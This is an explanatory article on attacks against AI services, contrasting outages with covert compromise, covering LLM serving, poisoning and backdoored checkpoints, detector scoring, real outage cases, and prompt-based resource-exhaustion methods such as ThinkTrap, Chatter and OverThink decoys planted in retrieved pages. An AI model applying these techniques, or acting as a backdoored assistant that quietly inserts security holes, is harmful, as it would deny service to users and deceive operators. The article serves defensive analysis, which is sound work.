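# Attacks that take AI systems offline, and attacks that leave them looking normal while compromised

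## Availability, integrity and what an operator can observe

An attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system can stop it from working, or leave it running but change what it does. Security engineers treat these as failures of two different properties, availability and integrity. A system has *availability* if it answers legitimate users within a useful time and at a bearable cost. An attack that makes a service unusable for them is a *denial of service*, such as one that makes a chatbot return an error message to every customer for an afternoon. A system has *integrity* if it does what its owner built it to do, with no unauthorised change. If somebody has made such a change and the system's ordinary outputs still look right, the result is a *covert compromise*. An example is a coding assistant that writes sound programs for everyone except one chosen company, where it inserts a security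 hole into the code.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks on generative systems (those that produce text, images or other content) by the attacker's goal. In an *availability breakdown*, the attacker disrupts other users' "timely and consistent access" to the system. In an *integrity violation*, the attacker forces the system to perform badly at its intended task and to produce output that suits the attacker. The taxonomy's two other goals, stealing private information and evading a system's restrictions on misuse, matter here only when they serve one of the first two.

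Because that definition includes the word "timely", a service that takes ten minutes to answer correctly has lost availability even though nothing has crashed. An integrity violation in NIST's sense is also wider than a covert compromise, because a cleverly worded input can make a model serve an attacker without changing the model itself. The technique also doesn't reveal the attacker's goal. The taxonomy lists *data poisoning*, placing chosen examples in training data to change what the model learns, under both headings, because an attacker who controls part of the data may use it to degrade a model in general or to change its behavior on one topic.

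Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers and networks around the model to ordinary cybersecurity. That boundary is less useful to whoever runs the service. Users who cannot get an answer have lost availability whether the attacker disrupted the network or the model. An intruder who overwrites a model file using a stolen password has broken integrity without any machine-learning technique.

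### One request, from prompt to answer

A large language model computes its answers using stored numbers called *weights*. It reads and writes text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides a request into a wait in the queue, a *prefill* phase and a *decode* phase. During prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Decoding stops when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a maximum length.

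For every token in the prompt and in the answer so far, the software stores intermediate results that later tokens need. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated the memory use of a model with 13 billion weights on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. The weights took up about 65% of the memory and the cache close to 30%. Each token needed 800 kilobytes of cache (two vectors of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at two bytes a number), so a request that ran to the model's limit of 2,048 tokens needed up to 1.6 gigabytes. The cache's share of memory, about 12 gigabytes, could therefore hold about seven such requests at once.

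Those figures are three years old, and engineers have since recovered much of the wasted memory. The systems that Kwon and colleagues measured reserved enough memory for the longest answer a request might produce, so only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held anything useful. Kwon and colleagues instead allocated memory in small blocks as the answer grew, which brought the waste below 4% in most cases, according to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026). GPU memory still limits how many requests one running copy of a model can serve together, according to *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026).

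Serving many requests together makes the business affordable, because a GPU that decodes for a single user leaves most of its computing power idle. Simple systems keep the same batch of requests until the slowest one finishes. Under *continuous batching*, which *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) credits to a system called Orca, the software removes finished requests from the batch after every step and adds waiting ones. A new request then waits for one step instead of the whole batch, if there is memory for it. When the cache fills up, the software pushes some running requests off the GPU and must recompute or reload their intermediate results before they can continue.

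Users share a machine, so a long answer to one person can delay everyone else's. When a request arrives, the operator cannot know how long the answer will be. This allows a *resource-exhaustion attack*, a denial of service that uses a few requests that each take a lot of computation, such as prompts that provoke extremely long outputs.

Operators defend themselves with quotas. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets separate ceilings on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. For Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest standard ceilings are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. A customer who used all 4,000 requests would have an average of 100 output tokens for each, roughly a paragraph. If each answer took 4,000 tokens, the customer would reach the output ceiling after 100 requests. A limit on requests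 alone would allow forty times as much output. The token ceilings therefore do more than the request ceiling to limit requests that use a lot of computation. A developer can also cap the length of a single answer.

A customer who exceeds a usage limit receives an error until the allowance refills, and one who reaches the monthly spending cap ($500 on the lowest standard tier) loses access until the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap. These limits apply to each organisation separately, so an attacker with a hundred accounts has a hundred times the allowance. Anthropic starts some new customers on lower limits partly for this sort of reason.

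### Where the model comes from, and who can change it

Several organisations usually contribute to a model before anyone uses it. *Pre-training*, the first and largest stage, teaches the model general patterns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the open web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may require 11 trillion tokens. Nobody can read that much text to check it, and anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting it included. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may also be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content.

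*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw model into an assistant, using example answers and people's comparisons of answers. They may recruit many people for this work, any of whom could contribute poisoned examples.

Training produces a *checkpoint*, a saved file of the model's weights. An attacker can compromise the model without touching the training data, either by overwriting this file or by offering a doctored checkpoint for download. Many companies build on checkpoints that somebody else trained, and fine-tuning does not reliably remove tampering. Researchers have planted *backdoors*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met, that survived fine-tuning. Someone who controls the serving software or the libraries it depends on can change the answers while the checkpoint stays intact. If a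 system fetches documents or web pages while it runs, an attacker who edits them controls part of the model's input, though not the model.

What an attacker knows about a model is separate from what they can change. Someone with *black-box access* can only query a model, while someone with *white-box access* can inspect its weights and internal activity. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights. An ordinary customer's black-box access can be enough to slow a service down. A covert compromise by definition involves a change, so someone must have been able to alter the data, the checkpoint or the software at some point in the model's history. The same two terms apply to defenders. A company that rents a model over the internet has only black-box access to it, even if it has good reason to inspect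 the model's internals.

Getting such a hold is difficult, and Vassilev and colleagues find only a few documented cases of real poisoning, in systems that kept learning from live input. The best known is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline. That poisoning was easy to notice, but exposure has since grown through scraped training data and third-party checkpoints, where a change can remain for a long time before anyone has a reason to look for it.

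### What an operator can watch

The organisation that runs a service can monitor whether it is reachable, how long it takes to respond, what resources it uses and what it answers. Reachability is the simplest to check. A program outside the network sends a short request at regular intervals and records whether a reply comes back. Engineers measure delay by the time to the first token and the time between tokens. A long queue increases the time to the first token, and a crowded GPU increases the time between tokens. *Beyond Binary Priorities* describes how a scheduler that favours one of these measures makes the other worse, so a rise in just one may reflect a scheduling choice. The operator can also track the tokens, processor time, energy and money that each request uses.

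These measurements are imperfect. The software that assigns requests to machines relies on periodic snapshots of queue length, cache use and requests in progress, and *Simulate Before You Scale* points out that these may be out of date by the time anyone acts on them. Large services also spread their logs over many machines. Still, delay and cost have normal ranges, so an operator can set an alarm for values outside them.

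The content of answers is much harder to monitor than availability. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems that practitioners report, drawn from three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. An operator needs correct answers to compare against, and once a system is in use these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Practitioners also lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for raising an alarm. The same instruction can produce a different result on a second try, so a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed model. Reading more of the traffic would help but would reduce users' privacy. For security monitoring in particular, the barrier the paper lists is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour. The study records opinions and published concerns and does not measure how often monitoring fails, but it suggests that people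 who run these systems do not consider checking content a solved problem.

Everyone can see the effect of an outage, even if its cause is disputed, but a covert compromise may have no visible effect that would prompt anyone to look for a cause. What NIST calls an *energy-latency attack* falls between the two. The attacker's inputs defeat the optimisations that normally limit computation, so delay and energy use rise steeply. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries. The answers may all be correct, so an operator who checked only uptime and accuracy would think the service was healthy.

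| | Outage | Correct answers at many times the normal cost | Covert compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Plain to everyone: errors or silence | Shows in delay, energy use and the bill | None in ordinary answers |
| Cause | Uncertain: an attack, a fault or a rush of real users | Uncertain: an attack, a fault or unusually heavy work | Hidden, and nothing prompts a search for it |
| Property lost | Availability | Availability; integrity as well, if someone altered the model to bring this about | Integrity |

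### How to score a detector

Researchers have built detectors that try to tell compromised models from clean ones. A typical detector gives each model a suspicion score and flags it if the score is above a threshold the user picks. Standard measures of a detector's performance include the *true positive rate*, which is the share of compromised cases it flags, and the *false positive rate*, which is the share of clean cases it flags.

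Suppose a detector scores four compromised models at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean models at 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, it flags three of the four compromised models, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five clean models, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the detector then flags only two of the compromised models. At 0.25, it flags all four compromised models and two clean ones.

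The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under this curve, the *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen compromised model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the compromised model has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

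A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still raise mostly false alarms when compromise is rare. If four of 1,000 downloaded models are compromised, the same detector with its threshold at 0.55 finds three of them but also flags about 199 of the 996 clean models. Somebody has to investigate every alarm, and only about one in 67 is genuine. For rare events, the more useful figure is the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, which can be poor even when the AUROC is high.

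## Floods, crashes and outages: telling an attack from a failure

A *distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack* is a denial of service in which many machines send traffic to the target at once. The attacker rarely owns these machines. Most are part of a *botnet*, a collection of computers, routers and cameras that somebody has infected and controls remotely. Thousands of machines can send far more traffic than one, and the defender has no single address to block.

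Some attackers fill the target's network connection with meaningless data. Others send well-formed requests, such as loading the home page or attempting to log in, which are harder to filter because each one resembles an ordinary visit. The flood need not involve the model at all. If it overwhelms the login system, customers see an error while the GPUs sit idle. (A resource-exhaustion attack does tie up the GPUs, and it leaves different traces.)

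The same service can fail without an attacker. A surge of real users can exceed its capacity, for instance after a product launch. A software fault can reduce that capacity. On 4 March 2026, an internal scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large backlog of queued actions all at once, which left too little model capacity for about half an hour (OpenAI, 2026). A supplier can also fail, and this can take down several AI companies together if they depend on it. On 19 July, maintenance by a cloud company disabled a database in one region, and some ChatGPT users could not load their conversations (OpenAI, 2026).

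### Why the errors look the same

A request to a chatbot first reaches a gateway, a server that checks the user's login and quota and passes the request to a machine running the model. If the request fails, the gateway returns an HTTP error code. Code 503 means that the service is unavailable, 504 that another server took too long to reply, and 429 that the user has sent too many requests. The gateway often cannot distinguish a crashed machine from an overloaded or unreachable one, because in each case it gets no reply.

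Even a specific error code can point to the wrong cause. On 2 June 2026, customers of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, received 429 errors although they had not exceeded their limits. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to a configuration change that made an internal service open connections repeatedly, using up shared capacity. A system that supports the request limits malfunctioned, and the software then treated customers as over the limit.

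On 14 July, ChatGPT's website timed out for about 40 minutes, much as it would under a flood attack. OpenAI (2026) explained that a routing change had sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. Eleven days later, users got 503 errors in what The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted as the company's fourth incident in four days. OpenAI blamed that outage on a configuration update incompatible with an internal service.

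An outage on 23 July set off defences meant for a flood. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure supplier's maintenance system removed network routes by mistake, which cut off traffic to and from one region. After service began to recover, the supplier's automatic DDoS protection switched on in further regions and dropped traffic, causing a second wave of errors. The episode lasted nearly seven hours. OpenAI mentions no attack and does not explain what activated the protection. One plausible reason is that many apps retry their failed requests at once after an outage, and the returning traffic can resemble a flood.

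### The evidence that separates them

An operator has to look behind the error messages, at its own traffic and logs.

| Evidence | DDoS attack | Surge of real users | Software fault | Supplier failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sources | Many addresses with no history of using the service | Known accounts, and new ones that go on to behave normally | No change before the errors | No change, or a sudden drop as requests stop arriving |
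| Request patterns | Repetitive; many senders never finish logging in or read the reply | As varied as usual | As usual, unless one particular request precedes each crash | As usual |
| Timing | Abrupt start and stop; the traffic may shift when defenders block it | Follows a launch, a news story or the working day | Often follows a software release or configuration change | Other customers of the supplier fail at about the same time |
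| Internal logs | Load rises before the errors | Load rises before the errors | Errors can begin while total load is normal | Calls to the supplier fail first |

Attackers may try to blur these differences by routing requests through home internet connections and imitating ordinary web browsers. A customer's badly written program may also send the same request thousands of times by accident.

A flood of requests can come from a company's own machines. In December 2024, a new monitoring service made every machine in OpenAI's clusters send demanding requests to the software that manages those clusters. Willison, in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, quotes the company's explanation that thousands of machines did this at once and overwhelmed the software. An engineer looking only at the load would have seen something very like a DDoS attack.

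The severity of an outage is also a poor guide to its cause, because a failure can disrupt a service more than many attacks do. When OpenAI's infrastructure lost network connectivity in June 2025, the company needed more than 15 hours to restore everything, and it reported that ChatGPT's error rates peaked at about 35%.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing something and watching what happens. On 14 July, OpenAI's engineers reversed the routing change at 5:18 p.m., and errors were back to normal by about 5:19. A flood would be very unlikely to end in that same minute by chance. If errors stop whenever a filter blocks a group of addresses and return whenever it lets them through, traffic from those addresses is very likely the cause.

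It also helps to know which features failed. On 21 July, people could not sign in to ChatGPT, but those already signed in could keep using it. OpenAI (2026) found the fault in a database behind the login system. Outsiders can check for themselves which features are working, but they have no access to the traffic or the logs, so they mostly depend on what the company chooses to publish.

### One request that crashes a server

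Some attackers can take a system offline with a single request. An *inference server* is the program that loads a model and runs requests through it. Many companies that host their own models use vLLM, an open-source inference server that grew out of Kwon and colleagues' work on memory management. Part of vLLM accepts requests from the web and passes them to an engine, which runs them by continuous batching. Normally the server rejects a malformed request and carries on. But an unhandled error inside the engine can end the whole process, along with every request in the batch.

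vLLM's developers disclosed a fault like this in May 2025, which the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists as CVE-2025-48942. A customer can ask vLLM for an answer in a fixed format by sending a schema, a description of the fields that the answer should contain. In versions from 0.8.0 up to the fix in 0.9.0, an invalid schema shut down the server. That August the developers disclosed another fault, CVE-2025-48956. A single request with an extremely large header, the part of a web request that carries information about it, could use up the server's memory. The sender did not even need to log in. Version 0.10.1.1 fixed it.

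Operators usually set crashed servers to restart automatically. The server must then reload the model's weights, which can take minutes for a large model, and the attacker can resend the request that crashed it as soon as it is back. Running several copies of the server may not help. If the gateway retries failed requests on other copies, it sends the harmful request to each copy in turn and crashes them all.

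When a request crashes a server, users see the same timeouts and 503 errors as in a flood, but traffic volume stays normal and the logs may show the same request just before every crash. Engineers can confirm the cause by sending that request to an isolated server. This would not prove an attack, since a developer who makes a mistake in a schema could send the same request.

### ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025

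In the industry's best-known DDoS case, ChatGPT went down for users around the world on 8 November 2023, two days after OpenAI presented new features at a developer conference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said use of the new features was far exceeding expectations and warned of instability. OpenAI later gave a different reason on its status page, an abnormal traffic pattern "reflective of a DDoS attack". Anonymous Sudan, a hacking group known for such attacks, claimed responsibility.

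Both explanations may be true. If a launch has already brought a service close to its capacity, a smaller flood can take it down, and the attacker gets more attention. OpenAI could compare the traffic with its normal patterns, so its statement is fairly good evidence of a flood, though not of who sent it, and the phrase "reflective of" leaves some doubt.

Anonymous Sudan's claim of responsibility adds little evidence, because anyone can read a status page and take credit for an outage afterwards, and a group that wants to be feared benefits from being believed. The group is a plausible culprit, since in October 2024 the US Department of Justice charged two Sudanese brothers with running it and blamed it for more than 35,000 DDoS attacks. Stronger evidence would be an advance announcement that named the target and the start and end times, or a description of the traffic with details that only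 OpenAI's logs could confirm.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, restricted new registrations in late January 2025, just after its free chatbot reached the top of Apple's US app chart, citing "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. Existing users could still log in. In its notice, DeepSeek did not specify the kind of attack. Closing registration keeps out a botnet that creates accounts, but it also relieves a service with more new users than it can handle, so the restriction would have made sense in either case. An overloaded company might prefer to blame an attacker rather than admit that it lacks capacity, but that is no reason to conclude that DeepSeek did so.

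### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (made by SpaceXAI, also known as xAI) all failed within an hour and a half. The sequence below comes from the companies' status pages and statements, collected by WIRED, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

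| Service | First trouble (UTC) | Recovery (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |

A status page may record when staff posted a notice rather than when the fault began, so small differences between these times are unreliable. OpenAI's history, as copied by Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), starts at 14:58, a quarter of an hour after the routing error. Claude's time is seven minutes earlier than Grok's, but this does not establish which failed first.

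WIRED notes that simultaneous outages would typically point to a shared supplier. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not name one, and CircleID reports that the public status pages of Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, on which much of the internet depends, showed no major incidents. A shared dependency that does not appear on those pages could still have caused the outages.

The case for a link between the Grok and Claude outages alone is stronger. Anthropic had signed a deal in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Colossus 1 is in Memphis, and SpaceXAI apologised for the outage there to its unnamed "impacted compute partners", so at least one customer was presumably affected. Anthropic's phrase "infrastructure issue" would be consistent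 with Anthropic being one of those partners.

Other details make the link less certain. ITPro lists several more companies that supply Anthropic's infrastructure, and SpaceXAI's apology did not mention Colossus 1 by name. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that SpaceX leased out the site because it could not get the site to work for its own models. If Grok was running on other machines, the failure must have extended beyond the ones Anthropic rented to affect both. When Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) appeared, Anthropic had not said whether its trouble was connected with the Memphis site. A failure in Memphis is still the most plausible connection between the two outages, but nobody had confirmed it.

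Some users on X suggested that people who could not reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. But OpenAI's explanation does not require extra users. In July a routing change had overloaded part of its system with ordinary traffic. Only OpenAI's traffic records could show whether an unusual number of people came to ChatGPT that morning.

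The remaining explanation is coincidence, which is more plausible than it sounds. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* uses the companies' published uptime to put ChatGPT's downtime at roughly eight hours in 90 days and Claude's at 13. If each outage lasted two hours, ChatGPT had about four and Claude six or seven. A ChatGPT outage and a Claude outage overlap if they start within two hours of each other, a four-hour window out of the 2,160 hours in 90 days. If the outages are independent, the expected number of overlaps in that period is about 4 × 6.5 × 4 ÷ 2,160 = 0.05, or about one every five years. If each outage lasted only half an hour, each company would have had four times as many, and an overlap would occur about every 15 months.

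The true rate is probably higher, because outages cluster in working hours, when engineers tend to release changes and traffic is heavy. A three-way coincidence would be much rarer than these figures suggest, but if the Memphis outage hit both Grok and Claude, only ChatGPT's timing needs to be a coincidence. In an earlier overlap, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all failed on one morning in June 2024, and Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) likewise raised the possibility of a wider infrastructure problem.

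None of the three companies' statements mentioned an attack. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reported the next day that nobody had publicly identified a DDoS attack, a supplier or a shared configuration error as a common cause, and that no company had yet published a detailed explanation. OpenAI has since added a write-up to its record of the incident. Elon Musk promised "corrective action" at SpaceXAI, but the company did not disclose what had gone wrong in Memphis.

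Much of the early news coverage relied on Downdetector, a website that counts user complaints. Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide, while Pulsetic counted a peak of 11 reports an hour for the same incident. Such counts depend heavily on how many people know about the tracker and how many use the service. According to Tom's Guide's *Are OpenAI and Claude down?*, ChatGPT at one point had more than 40,000 reports and Claude had 1,500, even though Claude had been having problems for longer.

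User reports are a better guide to when an outage starts than to when it ends. Engadget put the first complaints about ChatGPT at around 14:30 UTC, slightly before the time OpenAI later gave for the routing error, but reports had fallen almost to zero while OpenAI still listed a fault. User reports can also suggest an outage that the provider does not recognise. Complaints about Google's Gemini rose that morning too, but Google confirmed only a problem with newly created developer keys, not a general failure.

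A count of complaints doesn't show what caused an outage, yet guesses about the cause circulate with it. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, dates the outage to 3 June 2024 and says it was "possibly linked to Microsoft Azure". The date is wrong by more than two years, and Azure's public dashboard had shown no broad incident.

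## Prompts that exhaust the computers serving a model

A resource-exhaustion attack works because a request that takes almost no effort to send can take a great deal of computation to answer. Even for a twenty-word prompt, the server has to generate the whole answer, and the prompt's wording strongly affects how long that answer is.

Suppose a server produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, or 120,000 a minute. If an ordinary reply takes 500 tokens, the server can handle 240 of them a minute. An attacker can use all of that capacity by sending one request every five seconds, if each draws a reply of 10,000 tokens. If the operator caps replies at 2,000 tokens, those twelve requests a minute take only 24,000 tokens, which leaves room for 192 ordinary replies. The attacker would have to send 60 requests a minute to fill the server. However, the cap also cuts off honest users who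 need replies of more than 2,000 tokens.

The imbalance depends partly on how the service charges. At $4 per million output tokens, filling this server would cost the attacker about $29 an hour, which the provider would receive. An attacker on a free tier or a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra.

Long replies also use memory, which the example leaves out. They fill the key-value cache, so a server can run out of room for new requests while it still has computing power to spare.

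### From sponge examples to ordinary-looking requests

Shumailov and colleagues introduced *sponge examples* in 2020 for the language and vision models of the time. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) describes them as inputs constructed to maximise delay and energy use. An attacker with only black-box access can find them by running a program that makes random changes to a text, keeps the versions that cause the most delay or energy use, and repeats. The language attack suited translation systems, but according to *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), it does not carry over directly to modern chatbots.

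Early chatbots were also hard to provoke into long answers. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) tried 125 plain requests on seven models, such as repeating a word up to 16,000 times or writing an article of a given length. Replies averaged less than 2,000 tokens, because most models refused or stopped early. (Poisoned or damaged weights can also cause endless replies, but then somebody has changed the model.)

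*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that adjusts a prompt to make the end marker less likely throughout the reply. The program needs white-box access, which an attacker can get by downloading an open model. When Miao and colleagues re-tested Engorgio on three newer models, replies to simple maths questions became between 1.3 and 3.4 times as long. They had set the method's target length at 2,048 tokens, which may have limited the increase.

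In *Crabs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues present AutoDoS, an attack that works with black-box access. It builds what they call a DoS Attack Tree and keeps adding branches, so that one prompt contains many requests. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* credits it with large increases in delay across several models. The prompts are very long, which makes them easier to filter.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also needs only black-box access, and its prompts are just 20 tokens long. A program cannot change a word by a tiny amount to see whether the reply gets slightly longer, so ThinkTrap searches over lists of 20 numbers instead. A fixed random formula expands each list into the kind of vectors that models use to represent tokens, and the program picks the nearest real token to each vector from a public model's vocabulary. It sends the resulting text to the target,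 counts the tokens in the reply, and moves its next guesses towards the lists that drew the longest replies.

In June and July 2025 the team tried this on eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with replies limited to 4,096 tokens. For four of them, a search using 10,000 tokens found a prompt that produced a reply of the maximum length, at a cost of about 10 cents or less. The other four required searches of up to 100,000 tokens. The prompts worked poorly on models other than the one they were found for. Prompts found for one version of Llama, Meta's open model, produced replies of fewer than 800 tokens from other versions, although they did better on models fine-tuned on the same data from DeepSeek.

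A reply of 4,096 tokens is no longer unusual. *Reasoning models* write out their working before they answer, and in Miao and colleagues' tests one of them, QwQ-32B, averaged 3,956 tokens on ordinary multiple-choice maths questions without any attack. However, ThinkTrap showed that a short prompt could draw a reply of that length from models the attacker knew nothing about.

By July 2026, attackers no longer needed to search for such prompts. In *NaturalSloth*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of natural-sounding requests for impractical, pointless tasks and used several AI agents to produce more. These prompts drew excessively long replies from a wide range of proprietary and open models. Combining them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, made the replies even longer.

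In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a thousand variations of similar plain-language prompts on the model Qwen3-8B, and the average reply was 11.8 times as long as the prompt. Plain requests had mostly failed in 2024. They work better now most likely because newer models can sustain much longer answers. Li and colleagues could not make ThinkTrap work on Llama 2, an older model, and attributed the failure to its inability to write at length.

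In the Chatter attack, Miao and colleagues search for a 20-token prefix that makes the model open its reply with a short phrase casting doubt on its own approach. Reasoning models tend to follow such an opening with more checks and alternatives. The search also favours prefixes that keep later passages tied to the opening phrase and keep the choice of each next token uncertain, so the text is slow to settle on an answer. The opening phrase accounts for most of the effect. Without the other two aims, replies from the smallest model tested averaged 8,088 tokens, compared with 13,346 with them.

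The white-box version uses the model's gradients, which show how changing a token would affect the result. The black-box version builds a statistical estimate of which prefixes score well and tests the promising ones. Its score still depends on the probabilities that the target assigns to tokens, so it seems to need more information from the target than ThinkTrap does. Li and colleagues point out that popular services usually withhold these probabilities.

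Miao and colleagues ran several attacks on the same 100 primary-school maths problems, with replies limited to 16,384 tokens. R1-7B is a small model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, and gpt-oss-20b is an open model from OpenAI. Each cell shows the average reply length in tokens, then the share of correct answers.

| | R1-7B | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 (99.4%) | 991 (99.5%) | 253 (97.8%) |
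| Engorgio | 569 (98.4%) | 1,450 (99.6%) | 850 (97.7%) |
| OverThink, decoy from a template | 601 (99.7%) | 2,314 (99.3%) | 249 (97.5%) |
| OverThink, decoy rewritten by another model | 533 (95.5%) | 2,276 (97.7%) | 859 (97.2%) |
| Chatter, white-box | 13,346 (70.4%) | 3,298 (76.3%) | 1,980 (71.2%) |
| Chatter, black-box | 7,847 (67.6%) | 3,150 (66.0%) | 1,183 (83.0%) |

Chatter's headline result, replies 31.5 times the normal length, comes from the smallest of the three models. On QwQ-32B, replies are 3.3 times the normal length. Accuracy drops mainly because many replies reach the token limit before the model gives a final answer, so a user or operator who looked at the output would see that something was wrong.

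### OverThink: a correct answer at a higher cost

OverThink, which Kumar and colleagues published in February 2025, is harder to notice. The attacker plants a decoy problem in a web page or document that an AI system may later retrieve. When a user's question leads the system to that source, the model works through the decoy in its reasoning before answering. Many services hide the reasoning from users, who see only a slow reply and perhaps a larger bill.

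As the table shows, a decoy from a template more than doubled the length of QwQ-32B's replies and left accuracy almost unchanged. The same decoy had no effect on gpt-oss-20b, but a version that another model had rewritten over ten rounds made replies 3.4 times as long, again with almost no loss of accuracy. On a harder set of maths problems, however, the rewritten decoys reduced R1-7B's accuracy from 92.5% to 63.6%. Some decoys made replies shorter. Because these tests used benchmark questions, they measure what a decoy does once the model has read it, but not how easily an attacker could get a page retrieved.

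Most defences try to detect badly behaved customers, but here the request comes from an honest one. If the operator blocks the account or charges it for the extra tokens, it harms the victim a second time. The clearest sign of the attack would be that the same question takes far fewer tokens without the retrieved page. But an operator who runs questions twice to check this has to pay for the additional computation, and a question can legitimately need more reasoning when it comes with a long technical document.

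### Do long replies slow down other users?

A long reply becomes a denial of service when it delays other users as well as the person who asked for it. Published results on whether this happens look contradictory.

Li and colleagues report that ThinkTrap cut a service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal, and in some cases crashed it, while sending no more than ten requests a minute. They chose that rate because commercial services commonly allow it. Wang and colleagues found that attacks of this general type barely affected other users. When half to three quarters of all requests in their test were malicious, normal users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for the first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. They concluded that an attacker should target the software that schedules requests, called the serving framework, rather than the model.

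The ThinkTrap figures come from two separate experiments. Li and colleagues used a limited number of queries on the commercial models and measured only the length of the replies. They ran the overload tests on their own university's machines, and in their conference slides they describe the 1% figure as coming from "a simulated deployment" (Li and colleagues, 2026).

The test described in most detail used a model with 8 billion weights, running on four RTX 2080 Ti cards (gaming GPUs from 2018) through Transformers, a general-purpose software library for running models. Replies could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Each prompt kept the server working for about four minutes, and ten prompts arrived every minute, so about 40 were running before the first one finished. Memory use on the busiest card rose from under 4 gigabytes to 8, and after about 80 prompts many requests failed or timed out.

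This server had very little capacity. With replies capped at 256 tokens, ten prompts a minute require at most 43 tokens a second, but the server still slowed down considerably. It kept up when the cap was 128 tokens, which halves the maximum load. Ten ordinary requests a minute for 256-token paragraphs would presumably have slowed it too. The server in the example at the start of this section is about fifty times as fast.

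Weak hardware cannot be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues also tested a model with 70 billion weights on eight of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, and that service collapsed too. Its software, MindIE, handled requests strictly in order of arrival. The paper's introduction describes another setup, with 16 Ascend processors and five prompts a minute, so it is hard to tell exactly which machine produced the 1% figure.

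Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on vLLM, an open-source inference server, using an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. The server could run 16 requests at once. Under continuous batching, a malicious request that generates thousands of tokens occupies one of the 16 slots while shorter requests start and finish in the others. They calculate that the malicious request delays a new request by an average of at most the malicious request's prefill time divided by the number of slots. If that prefill takes 100 milliseconds, the average delay is at most about 6 milliseconds, however long the reply.

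The calculation assumes that the places are not all busy and that the cache has free memory. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so when the cache is too full for the next one, everyone behind it has to wait, including people whose requests are small enough to fit. If the requests already running need more memory than is free, vLLM evicts the most recent arrival and later has to redo that request's work.

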